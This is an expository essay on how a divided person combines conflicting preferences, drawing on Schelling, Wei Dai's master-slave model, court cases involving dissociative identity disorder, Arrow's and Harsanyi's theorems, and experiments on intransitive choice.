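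The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, since the impulsive self usually thinks only about the present. Schelling replies that the impulsive self can be just as cunning, and that the planning self may be brave only because it is not the one that will suffer. As a boy, Schelling admired an Antarctic explorer and decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening while he was warm, but every night he woke up cold, cursed the warm boy who had made it and resolved to put the blanket back. By the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again.

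Schelling's most extreme case is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. After the whale takes Ahab's leg, three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith burns the wound closed with a hot iron. Ahab understands that this may save his life, but he begs them not to do it. Most people think the sailors are right to ignore him, especially if he would thank them later. Schelling came to doubt that thanks would prove anything, since the Ahab who thanks them is no longer in pain. If the sailors then told him that his other leg was infected and needed the same treatment, he might want to take back his thanks, in case the sailors took them as permission.

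Schelling concludes that both selves can be authentic. Deciding between them is then like choosing between two people with opposite needs, and he knows no way to measure one's pain against the other's years of life. This is the problem of the common scale again, within one person. He thinks that in ordinary life a person has something like a referee who treats their different moods fairly, but he doesn't think this referee exists in cases like the smoker's and Ahab's. Shefrin and Thaler's planner, by contrast, is supposed to be such a referee.

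Schelling therefore has mixed feelings about letting people bind themselves by law. A person can make an enforceable promise to somebody else, but not to themselves, because they could release themselves from it at any time. He sees the appeal of changing this. A smoker might give the police permission to search her home for cigarettes, or have it made an offence to sell her any. But the wrong self could also use the law if it acted first. An alcoholic, for example, could protect his right to keep drink in the office. And a smoker who had bound herself permanently might learn that she was dying of something else and could safely enjoy a cigarette.

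### A hidden controller

Even the self that makes the plans may not be in control. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai (2009) describes an imaginary agent with two parts, to test proposals for working out what people really want and stating it in a consistent form. The "master" represents the unconscious mind and wants only health, sex, status and power. The "slave" represents the conscious mind and decides what the agent does. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

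The master can't choose actions directly, but it rewards and punishes the slave with pleasure and pain, and it can rewrite the slave's values. The slave knows nothing about this. For example, the master may make the slave love number theory because mathematics seems a good route to status. If politics later looks more promising, the slave suddenly decides that abstract mathematics is a waste of time. It can honestly say that it never cared about status. The model also explains why people who sought power for unselfish reasons may lose interest in those reasons once they have power.

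Wei Dai's model ignores akrasia, so it doesn't explain why the smoker breaks her resolution. But it does suggest that she may be wrong about why she made it. She may believe she wants to stop for her children's sake, when in fact the master gave her that wish because smoking had become unfashionable. If smoking came back into fashion, she might no longer find her reasons for stopping convincing.

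The model is only a sketch, and one reader objected that the master would need more control over pain than any part of a real mind has. If the master could turn pain off whenever that served its aims, torture wouldn't hurt. Similarly, a smoker's craving doesn't disappear when giving in would embarrass her.

Wei Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences count. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's goals seem to be the real ones, and the slave is just a means of achieving them. The master's goals also come closest to a fixed goal, since they stay the same while the slave's interests change. But the conscious person doesn't know about these goals and might reject them.

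If only the slave's preferences count, perhaps because only the slave is conscious, the answer depends on when we ask. The third possibility is a compromise between the two, though Wei Dai doesn't see the rationale for one. Sebo proposed that the employee's two selves agree on fair terms. The smoker could hardly do that with a part of herself that she doesn't know exists and that can change what she thinks is fair.

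## Defendants with dissociative identity disorder: which identity answers for the act?

Wei Dai's imaginary agent has a conscious part that knows nothing about the part shaping its values. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, report a more drastic ignorance. They have two or more distinct identities that take turns controlling what they do, and they report gaps in memory too large for ordinary forgetting. One identity may say it has no idea what happened while another was in control. If the person committed a crime during one of those gaps, a court has to decide whether they are guilty.

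### Trauma or suggestion

About 1.5% of American adults have the disorder in a given year, according to *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025). Researchers disagree about its cause. Under the trauma model, children who suffer severe and lasting abuse cope by separating unbearable experiences from the rest of their mental life. In one version, some identities handle work or childcare and don't remember the abuse, while others keep the memories and the fear that went with them.

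According to the sociocognitive model, patients have real psychological problems but learn to understand them as separate identities. Films and books may give them the idea. A therapist may also treat a change of mood as a new identity, or take a patient's lack of any memory of abuse as a sign of amnesia.

*The Overlap of Dissociative Identity Disorder and Narcissistic Features in an Adolescent*, a 2026 case report, calls the trauma model more widely accepted than the sociocognitive model. *Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder*, a 2022 review, cites a meta-analysis that found strong associations between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. But an association doesn't show that abuse splits a person into identities. Patients usually describe their first symptoms many years later, and no study has followed the disorder from its onset. Supporters of the sociocognitive model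 now accept that patients may have suffered trauma, but not that it directly caused their symptoms.

Huntjens, a longtime participant in this dispute, helped develop a third account, in which everyone has "modes" (passing states of emotion, thought and behaviour) and people with the disorder shift between them more abruptly. On this view, a patient may differ only in degree from the employee who has one outlook at work and another at home.

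None of these accounts settles whether the identities are sub-agents, because even a role someone picked up from a film could have its own aims and sometimes control what the person does.

### Do the identities lack each other's memories?

If the identities were completely separate, one shouldn't recognise what only another has learned. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) tested this in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, using a method for detecting concealed knowledge. They analysed results from nine patients. Each patient chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that reported amnesia for it, and both identities answered personal questions, such as what their favourite food was and who their best friends were.

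Two weeks later, the amnesic identity memorised three unrelated words. It then had to press "yes" whenever one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for anything else, within 0.8 seconds. The other words included details from both identities' answers. People take slightly longer to press "no" when a word means something to them. Amateur actors pretending to have the disorder and ordinary volunteers took the same test for comparison.

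| Average response time (milliseconds) | Irrelevant words | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 461 | 487 | 491 |
| Actors | 471 | 497 | 525 |
| Volunteers | 449 | 452 | 480 |

The volunteers had no other identity, so the words in that column meant nothing to them. The patients slowed down for the other identity's details almost as much as for their own, which suggests they recognised information they had said they didn't know. But with only nine patients, even the difference between their own details and irrelevant words was not statistically significant. The actors also failed to hide what they knew, so slower responses can't show whether a patient is sincere.

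*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) compared patients with actors feigning amnesia. One identity heard a story and the other heard a different one. The researchers then tested the first identity on both. The patients recognised 35% of the sentences about the other identity's story, compared with 1% for the actors and 2% for people who had never heard it. People who had heard both stories recognised 88%.

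A second experiment used simple tasks, such as colouring shapes or folding a paper pointer. The patients recognised 38% of the sentences about the other identity's tasks, and the actors recognised 3%. Guessing doesn't explain this, because the patients accepted very few false sentences. But they recognised 79% of the sentences about their own identity's tasks. Their scores for the other identity's tasks also varied so much that some patients may have recognised most of those sentences and others hardly any.

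Marsh and colleagues suggest that the patients have a mistaken belief about their memory. An identity that believes it can't reach another's memories may not search for them, or may assume that whatever comes to mind belongs to the other identity. The experiments can't rule out some real difficulty in remembering. They involved only 12 and 14 patients, all stable enough to switch identities on request. The wider evidence is also disputed. In 2025, Huntjens and others published a commentary challenging a meta-analysis on the subject.

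Identities could share memories and still have different aims. The employee, for example, remembers that she has a family but still ranks the jobs differently at the office. Neither experiment measured what the identities wanted, so neither can show whether they are sub-agents. But the results give courts a reason to be cautious when a defendant says one identity knew nothing about what another did.

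### Judging the identity in control

In *State v. Grimsley* (1982), a woman appealed her drunk-driving conviction to the Ohio Court of Appeals. Her blood alcohol was 0.21%, about twice the level at which Ohio law presumed a driver to be drunk. She said that news of a lump in her breast had made her switch from her usual identity, Robin, to Jennifer, who was impulsive and had a drinking problem. Ohio doesn't punish involuntary acts, such as movements during sleep, and she argued that her driving was also involuntary because Robin neither knew what Jennifer was doing nor could stop her.

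The judges disagreed, because "there was only one person driving the car". They held that it didn't matter which identity was in control, as long as that identity was conscious and acting by its own choice. They added that if Robin's lack of memory were an excuse, it would excuse every defendant with a blocked memory. They reversed the conviction, but only because the trial court had wrongly refused her a jury.

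Under this test, a court doesn't have to decide which identity is the real defendant. But if Robin is more than a name for one of the driver's moods, the test allows her to be punished for something she couldn't prevent.

### Judging the host

The Tenth Circuit took the other approach in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993). Bridget Denny-Shaffer, a nurse, posed as a medical student in a New Mexico hospital in 1991 and took a newborn baby. She drove to her former boyfriend's home in Texas and told him the child was his. She then went to her family in Minnesota, and police found the baby in her car on her way back. Psychiatrists for both sides diagnosed the disorder. They agreed that an identity named Rina, perhaps with another named Bridget, had taken the baby, and that Denny-Shaffer's main identity, Gidget, had not consciously taken part.

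Federal law excuses "the defendant" if a severe mental disease left them unable to appreciate what they were doing or that it was wrong. The trial judge applied this test to the identity in control. Nobody had shown that Rina failed to understand the kidnapping, so he rejected the insanity defence and sentenced Denny-Shaffer to 63 months in prison. The appeal court ordered a new trial, at which the jury was to consider whether Gidget, the "host" identity, had understood what was happening.

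That wouldn't necessarily have saved her from conviction. Kidnapping continues as long as the kidnapper holds the child, and Gidget sometimes knew she had a baby and introduced it as her own. Judge Logan wrote in a separate opinion that a jury could conclude Gidget had helped plan the crime, given the months of preparation, which included a faked pregnancy and a stolen placenta. At the trial, however, the defence psychiatrist had testified that hosts often cover up things they can't explain. She compared Gidget's behaviour to a time when Gidget, aged seven, woke to find crumbs although she should have been fasting before communion.

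The ruling treats the host as a controlling part. If the identities differ in what they understand, the host's understanding counts as the defendant's. Yet the same psychiatrist testified that Gidget did not control the other identities and could not have stopped the kidnapping.

The choice of host is also arbitrary. In a footnote, the judges adopt a definition of the host as the identity that controls the body for the largest share of a given period. Spending more hours in control doesn't make an identity wiser or give it authority over the others, just as being in the majority didn't give Korsgaard's ninety-eight voters authority.

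The result can also depend on the period used to decide which identity is the host. Hindley (1994), in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer and Multiple Personality Disorder*, imagines a gentle host, Abe, who shares a body with the violent Bob and can't control him. If Bob gradually took over more of the week, he would become the host, and his crimes would become the defendant's without any change in his character or Abe's. In the real case, the government's psychiatrist reported that Denny-Shaffer had let Bridget take control for much of her time in Gallup, New Mexico, where she was living before the kidnapping, so Bridget might have qualified as the host over those months.

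The appeal court nevertheless refused to treat the identities as separate legal persons. Prosecutors could not charge Gidget with helping Rina, because nobody can be their own accomplice. But one identity's ignorance could still excuse Denny-Shaffer.

Other courts have not settled the matter. A Hawaii court held in *State v. Rodrigues* (1984) that each identity needs its own assessment, but didn't explain what should happen if only some identities are guilty. In 1993, the Supreme Court of Washington declined to choose a test because it had too little information. MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder* reports that the insanity defence rarely succeeds in such cases.

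### One person or several?

The legal scholar Elyn Saks would excuse many more defendants. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke (2001), in *Criminal Law and Multiple Personality Disorder*, summarise the theory in her book *Jekyll on Trial*, which Behnke helped to write. In her view, a person with the disorder is responsible only if every identity acquiesced in the crime, either by taking part or by failing to prevent it when it could have. Suppose Abe and Bob both know that assault is wrong:

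| Who commits the assault | Identity in control | Host | Saks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, while Abe is unaware | Guilty | Excused | Excused |
| Abe, while Bob is unaware | Guilty | Guilty | Excused |
| Abe, while Bob knows and could stop him | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Saks's rule gives no identity priority, but it excuses all of a person's identities if even one was uninvolved in the act. The patients in the study by Huntjens and colleagues reported 13 identities on average, and one reported 39. The government's psychiatrist in the Denny-Shaffer case warned that under such a rule, hardly anyone with the disorder could be responsible for anything.

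Saks defends her rule in three ways. The identities may be separate persons, in which case punishing the body would mean jailing the innocent with the guilty. They may be similar enough to persons to deserve the same protection. Or they may be fragments of one deeply divided person, in which case the crime reflects too little of her to count as hers.

Saks bases the claim that the identities are persons on criteria from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which include rationality, language and self-consciousness. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke answer that these criteria distinguish persons from plants and animals but can't be used to count them. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens both meet all the criteria, but they are the same man. An ordinary person also meets them on Monday and again on Tuesday, and he is the same person on both days.

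They argue that a shared brain and converging memories are enough to make the identities one person. Robin and Jennifer share a brain, and each probably remembers something from before the disorder began, when there was clearly only one person. The memory experiments give this some support. However, the argument requires each identity to remember having an experience, not just know that it happened, and the patients Marsh and colleagues studied were less likely to report remembering the other identity's experiences than their own.

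Robin couldn't control her other identity, Jennifer, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke point out that nobody can control what they did yesterday either. If that were an excuse, every criminal would go free. Saks could object that yesterday's self is gone, while two identities are sometimes conscious at the same time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke reply that this overlap matters only if we already assume that the identities are like different people.

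They conclude that courts should ask whether the person understood and controlled the act at the time, as the Ohio judges did. This doesn't fully answer Saks's argument about a divided person, because the law excuses sleepwalkers without supposing that someone else was in the body, though a sleepwalker isn't conscious in the way Jennifer apparently was. Even if there is only one person to try, that person may still have several rankings.

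### Rovane on the bounds of an agent

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane asks which thoughts and intentions belong together, and not which body they are in. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke quote her, a set of them makes up one person when it meets three conditions:

1. The thoughts and intentions fit together well enough to make long, coordinated activities possible.
2. They include a commitment to particular projects that need such coordination.
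3. That commitment brings with it a commitment to overall rational unity, which means making the whole set fit together.

None of these conditions involves a body, so one human being could contain several agents, and a group of people could be one agent. The test would be hard to apply, as the kidnapping shows. If Gidget, Bridget and Rina were all working to get a baby and were committed to making their plans fit together, they were one agent, whatever each of them could remember. If Gidget was only covering up for the others, they may have been several agents.

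Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke object that a married couple can share the project of raising children, and try to make their plans consistent, without becoming one person. They also describe a man with manic depression who sees himself as a great artist when manic and wants to die when depressed. No project unites the two phases, but he is the same man throughout, and they think a court may punish him while he is depressed for a crime he committed while manic.

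Rovane might reply that being committed to unity means being open to criticism as irrational for falling short of it, whether or not one feels committed. The man with manic depression is then one agent, because he ought to reconcile his aims even if he doesn't try. Sinnott-Armstrong and Behnke think the same goes for people with dissociative identity disorder, since otherwise it would be hard to see why such people need treatment. That inference is weak, because people can need treatment when they are suffering or harming themselves, even if no one thinks their identities ought to share a single set of aims.

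Even a single agent in Rovane's sense need not have a fixed goal. The employee with two outlooks could be committed to reconciling them but not have managed it yet.

### Fusing the identities or helping them cooperate

Robin Grimsley had been in therapy since 1977 to integrate her identities into one. Traditional treatment still has the same goal. Therapists first try to make the patient safe and get the identities to cooperate, then help them share traumatic memories, and finally try to bring them together. Bachrach and Huntjens note that full integration isn't always possible or desirable, and that the aim may then be a stable inner life with several identities. That aim resembles Sebo's proposal that a person's different selves agree on fair terms.

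There is little evidence to support either aim. In the largest study of the traditional treatment, 226 patients improved slightly over 30 months, from 35.4 to 28.8 on a 100-point scale of dissociative symptoms. The study had no comparison group, so some patients might have improved without the treatment. In a randomised trial with 59 patients, adding group sessions to individual therapy did not reduce these symptoms.

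Some newer treatments try to weaken or dismiss certain identities rather than fuse them or negotiate between them. In schema therapy, patients learn to see their identities as modes, and the therapist helps them weaken the harsh, punishing ones. Six of eight patients no longer met the criteria for the disorder afterwards. Another method includes a farewell ritual: the patient thanks each unwanted identity for its help during the trauma and waves it goodbye. One patient who tried this also lost the diagnosis. Someone still has to choose which identities should go, and if the identities disagree, the one speaking to the therapist has an advantage much like the host's in court.

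In a third approach, the Unified Protocol, patients practise managing their emotions, and therapists avoid treating the identities as separate people. Six months after treatment, none of the five patients in one study met the criteria for the disorder. They still experienced different states but regarded them as aspects of themselves. These studies are very small, and no trial has compared the treatments. A patient who no longer meets the criteria may also still lack a single ranking of preferences, because the criteria concern distinct identities and gaps in memory, not whether the person wants the same things from one day to the next.

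## Faust and the three job offers: Arrow's theorem inside one person

In people with dissociative identity disorder, the identities take turns, and some believe they know nothing about the others. When all of a person's parts are present at once and know about one another, having each part rank the options and then holding a vote seems like a simple way to get a single ranking.

Faust, the scholar in Goethe's 1808 play, has parts of this kind. "Two souls, alas, do dwell within this breast," he complains to his assistant. One clings to worldly pleasures, and the other longs to rise above them. In 1986 the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause used him in a chapter called "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", about people who rank their options in several ways at once. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, explains that such a person's rankings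 do not in general combine into one. He adds that Krause later used the word "character" for the way a person chooses despite this. In the terms used here, a character is an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the rankings of several parts into one ranking or one choice.

### Majority voting among three parts

Suppose a doctor has three job offers. Job A is to run an understaffed public hospital in a remote region. Job B is at the public clinic near her home, and job C is at a famous private hospital an hour away. Three parts of her rank the jobs differently.

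| | Duty | Family | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

Duty and ambition prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Duty and family prefer B to C, so B beats C. But family and ambition prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each part has a consistent ranking, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

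The doctor is now vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she has accepted B, and a recruiter charges $20 for each change of job. Duty and ambition vote to pay for A, then family and ambition vote to pay for C, then duty and family vote to pay for B. She is back at B and has lost $60. Gustafsson's academic lost money to the dean in the same way, but the doctor has also followed the majority at every step to a result that all three parts think is worse, since each would rather have B and the $60 than B alone.

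She could protect herself by thinking ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that swapping A for C would lead her back to B. A beats B on both duty and ambition, so she keeps A, having paid only once. But if she had started with A instead of B, the same reasoning would have left her with C.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss another way to stop the pump in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, dropping an option for good once it loses a vote. The order of the votes then determines the result. If the doctor first compares A with C, C wins but then loses to B. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with A and B, she ends up with C. Anyone who knew her rankings could get her to take any of the three jobs by choosing which two she compares first.

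Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on twelve equally important dimensions. With twelve options, this person's preferences can form a cycle even under the very tempting rule that an option is better if it wins on eleven of the twelve dimensions.

### Arrow's five conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He was thinking of societies, but the conditions he set, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists in their modern form, also make sense for the parts of a person:

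- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result however the parts rank the options.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Pareto condition: if every part prefers one option to another, so does the person.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the person's ranking of two options depends only on how the parts rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no part whose strict preferences the person always shares, whatever the other parts prefer.

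The fourth condition means, for example, that the doctor shouldn't change how she ranks A against B just because C now ranks lower on ambition. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator, so no rule can meet all five.

The usual proof relies on decisive groups. A group of parts is decisive if the doctor prefers one job to another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other parts prefer. By the Pareto condition, her three parts together are decisive. The proof shrinks this group until only one part is left.

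Suppose that duty and family are decisive together, and that the parts rank the jobs as in the table:

1. Duty and family both prefer B to C, so the doctor prefers B to C.
2. The rule also has to rank A and C. If it ranks A higher, duty has prevailed against both other parts, since family and ambition prefer C.
3. If it doesn't rank A higher, C is at least as good as A. Since B is better than C, B must also be better than A. Family has then prevailed against both other parts, since duty and ambition prefer A.

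Either way, one part has won alone on one pair of jobs. By independence, it will win on that pair whenever the parts divide the same way over it, no matter where they rank the third job.

This power extends to the other pairs. Say duty won on A against C. Now suppose that duty ranks the jobs A, C, B, while family and ambition both put C first and may rank A and B in either order. The doctor prefers A to C because duty wins there, and she prefers C to B because all her parts do. So she prefers A to B. By independence, this preference can't depend on where any part ranks C, so she prefers A to B whenever duty does. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

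The proof doesn't depend on its starting assumption that duty and family are decisive together. Applying the same reasoning to all three parts shows that either one of them is decisive alone or the other two are decisive together.

Arrow's theorem applies to Faust because two souls are enough for it. Suppose one soul ranks three options C, A, B from best to worst, and the other ranks them B, C, A. A vote between them ties A with B and B with C. In a consistent ranking, A would then tie with C, but both souls prefer C to A.

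If duty is the dictator, the doctor has a consistent ranking, so no recruiter can pump her for money. But she will take A even if it ranks last of the three by both family and ambition. Those two affect her choice only between offers that duty ranks equally.

Plato hoped to avoid this problem by putting reason in charge, because reason was supposed to consider the good of every part. But if reason knows only how the other parts rank the options, it needs a rule for combining their rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too.

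### May's marriage candidates

The mathematician Kenneth May tested whether individuals' choices form cycles like this. Moscati's *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004) describes the experiment as simple and fairly informal. May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students saw only two candidates at a time, each pair on a different occasion, and they weren't allowed to say they were indifferent.

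Seventeen of the students (27%) made circular choices, all preferring the first candidate to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In each pair, the candidate they chose was better on two of the three qualities, so May concluded that they were following something like majority rule.

Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would choose in a circle a quarter of the time, so 62 coin-tossers would produce 15 or 16 cycles, close to the 17 May found. But about half of those cycles would run the other way. The chance of 17 random cycles all running in the direction May predicted is about 1 in 131,000. The shared direction also answers critics who blamed the missing indifference option, since indifferent students picking at random should have produced cycles in both directions.

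The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, and 21 of them ranked them in order of intelligence. Intelligence seems to have decided the ranking for those 21, as if one part of the person were in control. The rest may have weighed the qualities against one another. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argues that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. His experiment supports the weaker claim that some people have circular preferences when the options are designed to make their standards conflict.

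Later studies have not settled how common this is. Moscati describes an experiment in which the sociologist Arnold Rose showed 74 students every pair of crimes from a list of 13 and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. All but three students made at least one circular set of judgements. When they repeated the task two months later, over 90% of the original cycles had disappeared and new ones had taken their place. Rose attributed the cycles to carelessness. However, his students were judging by a single standard, seriousness, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whose standards conflict.

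In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He returned to the choice of partners, asking participants to choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for both short and long relationships. Four models that assume transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four models that allow cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue more generally that nobody has unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals, partly by re-examining a well-known experiment by Tversky.

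But majority voting produces cycles only when the options conflict in a particular way, so a test with ordinary options could easily miss them. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries to elicit cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. Their lotteries don't pit duty against family, though, so the finding is only indirect evidence about divided people.

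### Is one person better off than a committee?

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, challenges the assumption, held by many economists and philosophers, that individual choice raises fewer problems than collective choice. If a person judges the options by several conflicting standards, those standards are like the members of a committee, and whatever makes it hard for the committee to agree also makes it hard for the person to decide.

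Kavka thinks that a person's parts can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. The loyal and impartial parts that took turns with the money faced one. Each did better on its own day by giving everything to its favourite, but both would have done better by always splitting the money.

The philosopher Susan Hurley had already argued, in 1985 and 1989, that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when a person is weighing moral values. A voting system has to work for any set of votes because voters can change their minds, but a given moral value can rank the same options in only one way. If the doctor's duty is to go where patients need her most, only one ranking of the three jobs fits that duty, and a part of her that ranked them differently would not be duty. The rule for combining her values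 therefore doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings, and without that condition Arrow's proof fails.

This works better for values than for sub-agents. The doctor's ambition might be for fame this year and money next year, which would change its ranking of the same three jobs. If she wants one lasting way to make decisions, it has to handle both rankings.

Hurley's argument also doesn't settle which job the doctor should choose. The doctor's parts disagree about every pair of jobs, so the Pareto condition rules out none of the 13 possible rankings of the three jobs, counting those with ties.

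If only one set of rankings matters, a "dictator" may also be harmless. Suppose the doctor thinks hard about all three parts' concerns and ends up ranking the jobs A, B, C. Her ranking matches duty's, but duty need not have imposed it. The economist Aanund Hylland made this point about democracies, where one voter may happen to be on the winning side of every issue. To know whether the ranking is the doctor's own or only duty's, we would have to know how she reached it.

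In 1976 other economists proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of rankings, provided the rankings are varied enough. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat any two pairs of options alike if the parts divide over them in the same way. If duty and ambition outweigh family on one pair of jobs, they must do so on every pair. But the doctor has good reason to reject neutrality. She might let duty and ambition win when the harm to her family is a longer commute, but not when a sick child would have to move away from a specialist.

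A different way to avoid the theorem is to find some order in the parts' disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge:

- Papa Bear ranks the options hot, warm, cold.
- Mama Bear ranks them cold, warm, hot.
- Baby Bear ranks them warm, hot, cold.

Each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it is from that temperature. The economist Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, called single-peaked, majority voting always produces a ranking. The middle voter's favourite comes top, so the bears eat warm porridge. If the doctor's three parts differed only about how far from home she should work, they could rank the job offers by majority vote.

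But her parts conflict because they care about different things. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List considers groups whose members rank the options separately on several dimensions, as a government might rank industrial policies by economic growth, employment and environmental effect. List shows that even if the members' rankings are single-peaked within each dimension, any rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions makes one dimension dominant, and the others can at most break ties. List adds that this may be acceptable when people agree on which dimension matters most, but that they often disagree about this at least as much as about how the options rank on each dimension.

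### How much does each part care?

The doctor could also object that rankings leave out how strongly each part feels. Perhaps family would only mildly regret A, while duty would be ashamed of C. Arrow deliberately excluded strength of feeling because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each individual's preferences doesn't avoid an impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between individuals. A weighted sum assumes that they can be.

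Still, it may be easier to compare strengths of preference within one person than between two. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people can trade one quality off against another, and are more inclined to once they notice they are choosing in a circle. The doctor may well decide that she cares more about B than about A when she sees she has to stop somewhere. But it isn't clear whether she has discovered how much her parts cared all along or has just made a decision.

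Grades need less information than exact strengths. Suppose each part gives each job one of five grades, from excellent to terrible, and the doctor ranks the jobs by their middle grade.

| Job | Duty | Family | Ambition | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| B | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| C | Terrible | Poor | Excellent | Poor |

The parts rank the jobs as before, but now there is no cycle, and B wins. With an odd number of parts, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading.

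Grading works only if the parts mean the same thing by each grade, so it needs a common scale, just as numerical scores do. Suppose duty grades more harshly and calls A good, B poor and C terrible. It still ranks the jobs in the same order, but B's middle grade falls to poor and A wins. To know which result is right, the doctor would need to know whether duty cares less about B or just has higher standards.

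She could instead keep to rankings and give up independence. Under the Borda count, each part gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. All three jobs then score six, so the doctor is indifferent between them. If the private hospital withdraws its offer, and each part gives two points to its preferred remaining job and one to the other, A beats B by five points to four. So her preference between A and B depends on whether the private hospital's offer is available.

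### Choosing without a ranking

Some philosophers would not require the doctor to give up her cyclic preferences. *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, a 2022 article, argues that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that transitivity is an important requirement but deny that it always outweighs others. They discuss an example of Tversky's in which an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise. The employer therefore treats scores within three points of each other as equal, and in those cases hires the more experienced candidate.

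This policy seems sensible, but it can produce a cycle. A candidate with a score of 115 and seven years' experience beats one with 117 and three years, who beats one with 120 and no experience. But the last candidate beats the first, because a gap of five points is too large to ignore. So a reasonable rule for comparing two options can fail to rank three, even for someone with no conflicting parts.

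Few doctors will meet a recruiter who offers to swap their job again and again, but this doctor still has to choose among the three offers she already has. Whichever job she takes, a majority of her parts would prefer a specific one of the other two. Her pairwise preferences therefore don't identify a best job, and no utility function can represent them, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

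She might instead require only that her strict preferences be transitive, so that A could be as good as B and B as good as C without A being as good as C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, a group of her parts then controls her preferences. She prefers one option to another whenever every part in the group does, and each of those parts can veto any preference that goes against its own.

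If duty, family and ambition each have a veto, the doctor prefers none of the three jobs to any other. The rule would count her as indifferent between A and B, but she isn't, because a slightly higher salary for A wouldn't make her prefer it as long as family still preferred B.

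## A person who half believes two moral theories: when a weighted sum is a single goal

The doctor's three parts only ranked the job offers, and Arrow's theorem limits what anyone can build from rankings. Parts that also have consistent preferences between gambles have utility functions, which contain more information than rankings. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine such parts is to take a weighted sum of their utilities.

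Harsanyi was writing about societies, but the conditions also make sense for a divided person:

- Each part maximises expected utility.
- The person as a whole does too.
- The parts and the person all assign the same probabilities to events.
- The Pareto condition holds, and the person is also indifferent between two options whenever every part is.

The example of the loyal and impartial parts shows why these conditions lead to a weighted sum. The loyal part scored giving all the money to the brother at 10, splitting it at 6, and giving it all to strangers at 0. The impartial part scored the same options at 0, 6 and 10. If a fourth option, giving most of the money to the brother, scores 8 for the loyal part and 3 for the impartial part, then a coin toss between giving the brother everything and splitting the money has the same average scores. Both parts are indifferent between the toss and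 the new option, so the person must be too. Someone who maximises expected utility values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the new option's utility must be halfway between the utilities of giving the brother everything and splitting the money. The same reasoning applies to every option whose scores match the average scores of some gamble, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) satisfies all these requirements.

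This is the strongest result in favour of a fixed goal. Once the person has settled the weights, they have one fixed utility function that can take every part into account. Any other way of combining the parts breaks one of the four conditions.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the choice can depend on small differences in them. Raising loyalty's weight from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the choice from splitting the money to giving it all to the brother. The theorem even allows a weight of 1 for loyalty and 0 for impartiality, in which case loyalty alone determines the choice.

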